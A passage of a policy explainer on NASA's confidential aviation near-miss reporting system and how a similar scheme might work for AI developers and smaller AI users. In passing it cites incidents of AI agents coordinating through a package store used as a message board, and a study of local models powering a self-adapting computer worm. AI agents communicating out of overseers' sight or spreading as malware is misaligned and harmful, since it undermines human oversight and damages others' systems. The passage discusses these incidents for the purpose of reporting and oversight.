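After the 1974 crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for confidential reports of near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the programme, which became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

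A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, fills in a form with a detachable strip for the pilot's name. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it as proof of filing. Its analysts remove identifying details before the report enters the public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA warns the FAA and others.

Two protections encourage people to file. Federal regulations bar the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes, and NASA passes those cases on with the names attached. The FAA may also learn of the same mistake from another source, such as a controller. It can then still record a violation, but it waives the fine or the licence suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

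- The mistake was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the mistake or of learning about it.

This immunity is narrower than the protection in H.R. 9477, which covers any reportable event, however serious. A pilot who waits a month to report also loses it. Airlines must still report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, so confidential reports add to the mandatory ones.

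NASA's system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but they can't show how often anything goes wrong, and NASA warns users of the database not to draw such conclusions. The government has good figures for flights and flying hours, but nobody knows what share of mistakes people report, and that share varies. A pilot who thinks a controller noticed an error has far more to gain from filing a report than one whose error went unseen. Both pilots on a flight and the controller may also report the same event. The reports show that a problem exists and often why, but their number is only a rough minimum for how often it happens.

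### What would work for AI developers

An AI scheme could copy several features of NASA's. Reports could go to officials who can't punish developers. NIST is an obvious candidate because it doesn't regulate AI companies. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill that would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws, with common definitions and a national database. Developers could be protected only if they reported promptly, which would give them a reason to look for incidents and decide quickly whether to report them. The protection could exclude deliberate concealment and incidents that injured people. States could test this on a small scale by trying out safe harbours, as GovAI suggests, which protect companies that report early and candidly.

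An anonymous report can hide which of many thousands of American airline pilots wrote it, but it would not hide an AI developer, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Any official or competitor who read that 700 agents had used a software package store as a message board would know which company was involved. Developers would have to rely on legal protection and secrecy instead, and secrecy would make it harder to share the lessons of a near miss.

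The incentives also differ, because NASA's scheme protects individuals from losing their licences, which is what pilots fear. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has little to fear from a $1 million fine and much more from customers, investors and private lawsuits, none of which a regulator's promise would bind. H.R. 9477 would give companies something they want by barring the reports from court. That would put victims such as Hugging Face at a disadvantage, since they might need the report to find out what had happened to them.

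Employees are more like pilots than companies are. At OpenAI, somebody on the internal team that saw the message board in May could have sent a confidential report without waiting for the company to decide what the messages meant. The company might still guess who wrote it, because few people would have seen the logs. Pilots usually know about a mistake by the time they land, but an agent's behaviour becomes known only if somebody reads its records. GovAI's proposal to specify which data developers must preserve would therefore matter even if the confidential channel worked perfectly.

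NASA's approach may suit the many smaller organisations that run AI agents better than it suits the leading developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that publicly available models urgently need independent incident reporting too. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Hundreds of thousands of agent tools were already in circulation by early 2026. Reports would be much easier to keep anonymous if thousands of hospitals, banks and software firms filed them, and a database could reveal a fault that each organisation had seen only once. But no licence connects these organisations to a regulator, so a promise not to punish them would give them little reason to file.
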